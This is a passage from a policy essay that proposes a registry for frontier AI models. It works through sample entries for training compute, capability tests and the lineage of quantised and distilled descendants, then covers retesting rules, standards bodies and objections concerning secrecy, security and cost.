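| Field | Sample value | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Example-1, release of 5 October 2026 | Public |
| Fingerprint of the weights | A short code calculated from the parameters | Public |
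| Parent model | None | Public |
| Teacher model | Unreleased model from the same company; wrote 3 trillion of 15 trillion training tokens | Regulator |
| Counting rule | European Commission guidelines of July 2025, cumulative compute | Public |
| Total under that rule | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | Regulator and companies that modify the model; the public sees "10^25 to 10^26" |
| Method | Operations per active parameter per token, added up by phase | Regulator |
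| Error range | ±10%, or 9.9×10^24 to 1.21×10^25 FLOP | Regulator |
| Hardware check | 1.45×10^25 FLOP from chip counters; 1.15×10^25 after subtracting recomputation | Regulator |
| Computation outside the total | Teacher's training 3×10^25; failed runs 5×10^24; recomputation 3×10^24 | Regulator |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one parameter changes. An evaluator can record the hash during a test, so a company can't have one version tested and release another under the same name.

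The error range extends slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company still has to notify because its best estimate is above the threshold, but the regulator can see from the range that the classification is borderline.

A second table breaks the total down by phase and number format:

| Phase | 8-bit FLOP | 16-bit FLOP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5×10^24 | 1.5×10^24 | 9.0×10^24 |
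| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0 | 6×10^23 | 6×10^23 |
| Rollouts | 2×10^23 | 0 | 2×10^23 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.2×10^24 | 0 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Total | 8.9×10^24 | 2.1×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 |

This breakdown is the most useful part of the entry, because regulators with different rules can all work from it. Someone who counts only parameter updates can add the first two rows and get 9.6×10^24. Adding everything the first table lists outside the total gives 4.9×10^25. A regulator that weights operations by bit length can calculate

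(2.1 × 10^24) + (8.9 × 10^24) × 8/16 ≈ 6.6 × 10^24

in 16-bit equivalents. The company only has to do its accounting once, and nobody has to settle which rule is best before the registry can open.

The capability part of the entry needs a column for each test. These are two examples:

| Field | General test | Cybersecurity test |
|---|---|---|
| Test and version | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions | Simulated company network, version 2 |
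| Result | 74%, average of three runs | 3 successes in 10 runs |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of about 3 points | True success rate between 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence |
| Baseline | A dated reference model, which scored 50% under the same conditions | Skilled professionals, who took about 15 hours |
| Conditions | No tools, high reasoning effort | Command line, $100 per run, safeguards off, no active defenders |
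| Evaluator | The provider | An independent organisation |
| Date | 20 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| Who can see it | Public | Regulator; the public sees that the test took place |

The uncertainty row would stop people from reading too much into small differences between models.

### Linking a model to its descendants

A model can inherit abilities through copied weights or through distillation. A registry should record these as different types of link, because the Commission treats the parent model's compute differently in each case.

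A quantised version of a model must count the original's training compute, because it consists of the original's weights at lower precision. According to the Commission's FAQ, a student model trained on synthetic data from another model does not have to count that model's training compute. If the developer starts the student from a trimmed copy of the teacher's weights, however, the compute behind those weights does count. Lawyers have already found the difference confusing. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, published by Technology's Legal Edge in July 2025, says that distilled and quantised versions must both take account of the original model's FLOP.

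Four invented descendants of Example-1 show how the links would work:

| Descendant | Link to Example-1 | Compute recorded | Place in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy by the same company | Weights | 1.1×10^25 FLOP, with no new training | New version in the same entry |
| Update by the same company, with more reinforcement learning | Weights | 1.25×10^25, of which 1.5×10^24 is new | New version in the same entry |
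| Fine-tuned version by another company | Weights | 2×10^24 new, 18% of the original | Short entry of its own |
| Distilled model with 8 billion parameters | Outputs, for 1 trillion of 5 trillion training tokens | 2.4×10^23 for training and 2×10^23 for generating private data | Full entry of its own |

The distilled model's 4.4×10^23 FLOP is a small fraction of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so a regulator who saw only that number might never examine the model. If the registry entry also links to the much larger model that generated a fifth of its training text, the regulator might decide to test the distilled model.

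Links between weights would also reveal a gap in the one-third rule. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute behind the version it received. Each addition is less than a third, so none of the companies would normally become a provider under the Commission's criterion. But the total compute has grown by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. If the original model took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the total for the final version is about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, and nobody has had to document that version as a whole.

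### When a version needs new scores

No threshold for additional training compute seems low enough to be a safe trigger for retesting a model. Tülu 405B improved after a tiny amount of preference training, and better tools can raise a model's scores with no training at all.

It would be better to retest based on what has changed. Every released version with new weights could get a short general test, which is fairly cheap to run. If the score rose by more than the margin of error, or if the developer had trained the model for something sensitive such as finding software flaws, an independent evaluator would repeat the tests for specific dangers. The evaluator should also repeat them when the developer gives the model substantially better tools. A quantised copy would need only the short test, mainly to confirm that it performs about as well as the original.

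Test results should also have a time limit, because people find new ways to use old models. The Act already requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date while the model is in use, but it doesn't specify how often to rerun a test. Once a year seems reasonable for models near the frontier. Continuing to test a model every year after much stronger ones are widely available would mostly waste money.

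### Who could maintain the standard

No published standard covers all of these fields. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a separate ISO/IEC technical specification describes how to measure the performance of classification systems. Neither gives a method for counting training FLOP.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards for high-risk AI systems, not for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission points providers to the Code of Practice. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

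NIST's draft on benchmark testing comes closest for capability. The international network of AI safety institutes has also run joint tests, which are a good practical guide to the conditions an entry must record. For compute, the most detailed official texts are the annex to the Commission's guidelines and the expert reports that its Joint Research Centre commissioned.

The Commission could make a counting method binding without waiting for a standards body. Article 53(5) of the AI Act empowers it to prescribe methods for measuring and calculating the entries in the technical documentation, specifically including those for compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission's FAQ discusses this power in connection with energy use, which the AI Office may have to estimate from training compute. A common method for energy would therefore be unreliable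 without one for compute.

Splitting the work by how fast each part changes seems sensible. The fields of an entry and the definition of an operation could stay the same for years, so ISO and IEC could maintain them despite their slow procedures. Tests need to be chosen and retired more quickly, and the AI institutes are better placed to do this because they run the tests themselves. Each regulator would keep its own counting rule and thresholds, and the entry would state which rule was used to calculate the total.

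### Objections to a registry

Companies will object first that entries would expose trade secrets, including how efficient their methods are. Showing the public only a range, as in the sample entry, removes most of that information, though a model's presence on an EU list still suggests that training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers may also have to notify the Commission before training starts, and publishing the entry then would reveal a secret project to competitors. The public part should therefore appear only when the model is released.

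The security objection is harder to answer. A database of the most dangerous models' abilities would be a valuable target for spies, and each authority given access makes a leak more likely. A registry can limit the damage by storing results and fingerprints but never weights, and by leaving detailed logs of attacks with the evaluators. Officials would still have to protect it about as well as companies protect their own evaluation results. This risk is a reason to restrict access to certain fields, but the Commission already has much of the information in its files and needs to protect it there too.

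The main worry for small developers is cost. Filling in the compute fields shouldn't take long for anyone who planned a training run, but testing can be expensive. At the cost per task reported for Claude Fable 5.2, a test with 200 tasks would cost about $5,300, which is a real expense for a university group, though trivial for a company that spent tens of millions on training. If the registry had covered models above 10^23 FLOP, it would have had more than 200 entries, most of them for models that nobody considers dangerous. Recording the version, parent model, counting rule and total compute would be enough for these models, and the regulator could pay to test the few that looked unusual.

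Finally, scores go out of date, as those on SWE-bench Verified did. If a registry kept only the latest score, nobody could see which test an earlier decision had relied on. Evaluators should add new results without deleting old ones and mark a test as withdrawn when it stops working. They should also keep the model's answers so they can regrade them if a test's automatic checks turn out to be faulty. Regrading won't help if the model saw the questions in training. Someone then has to run a new test on the old model, which requires a saved copy.
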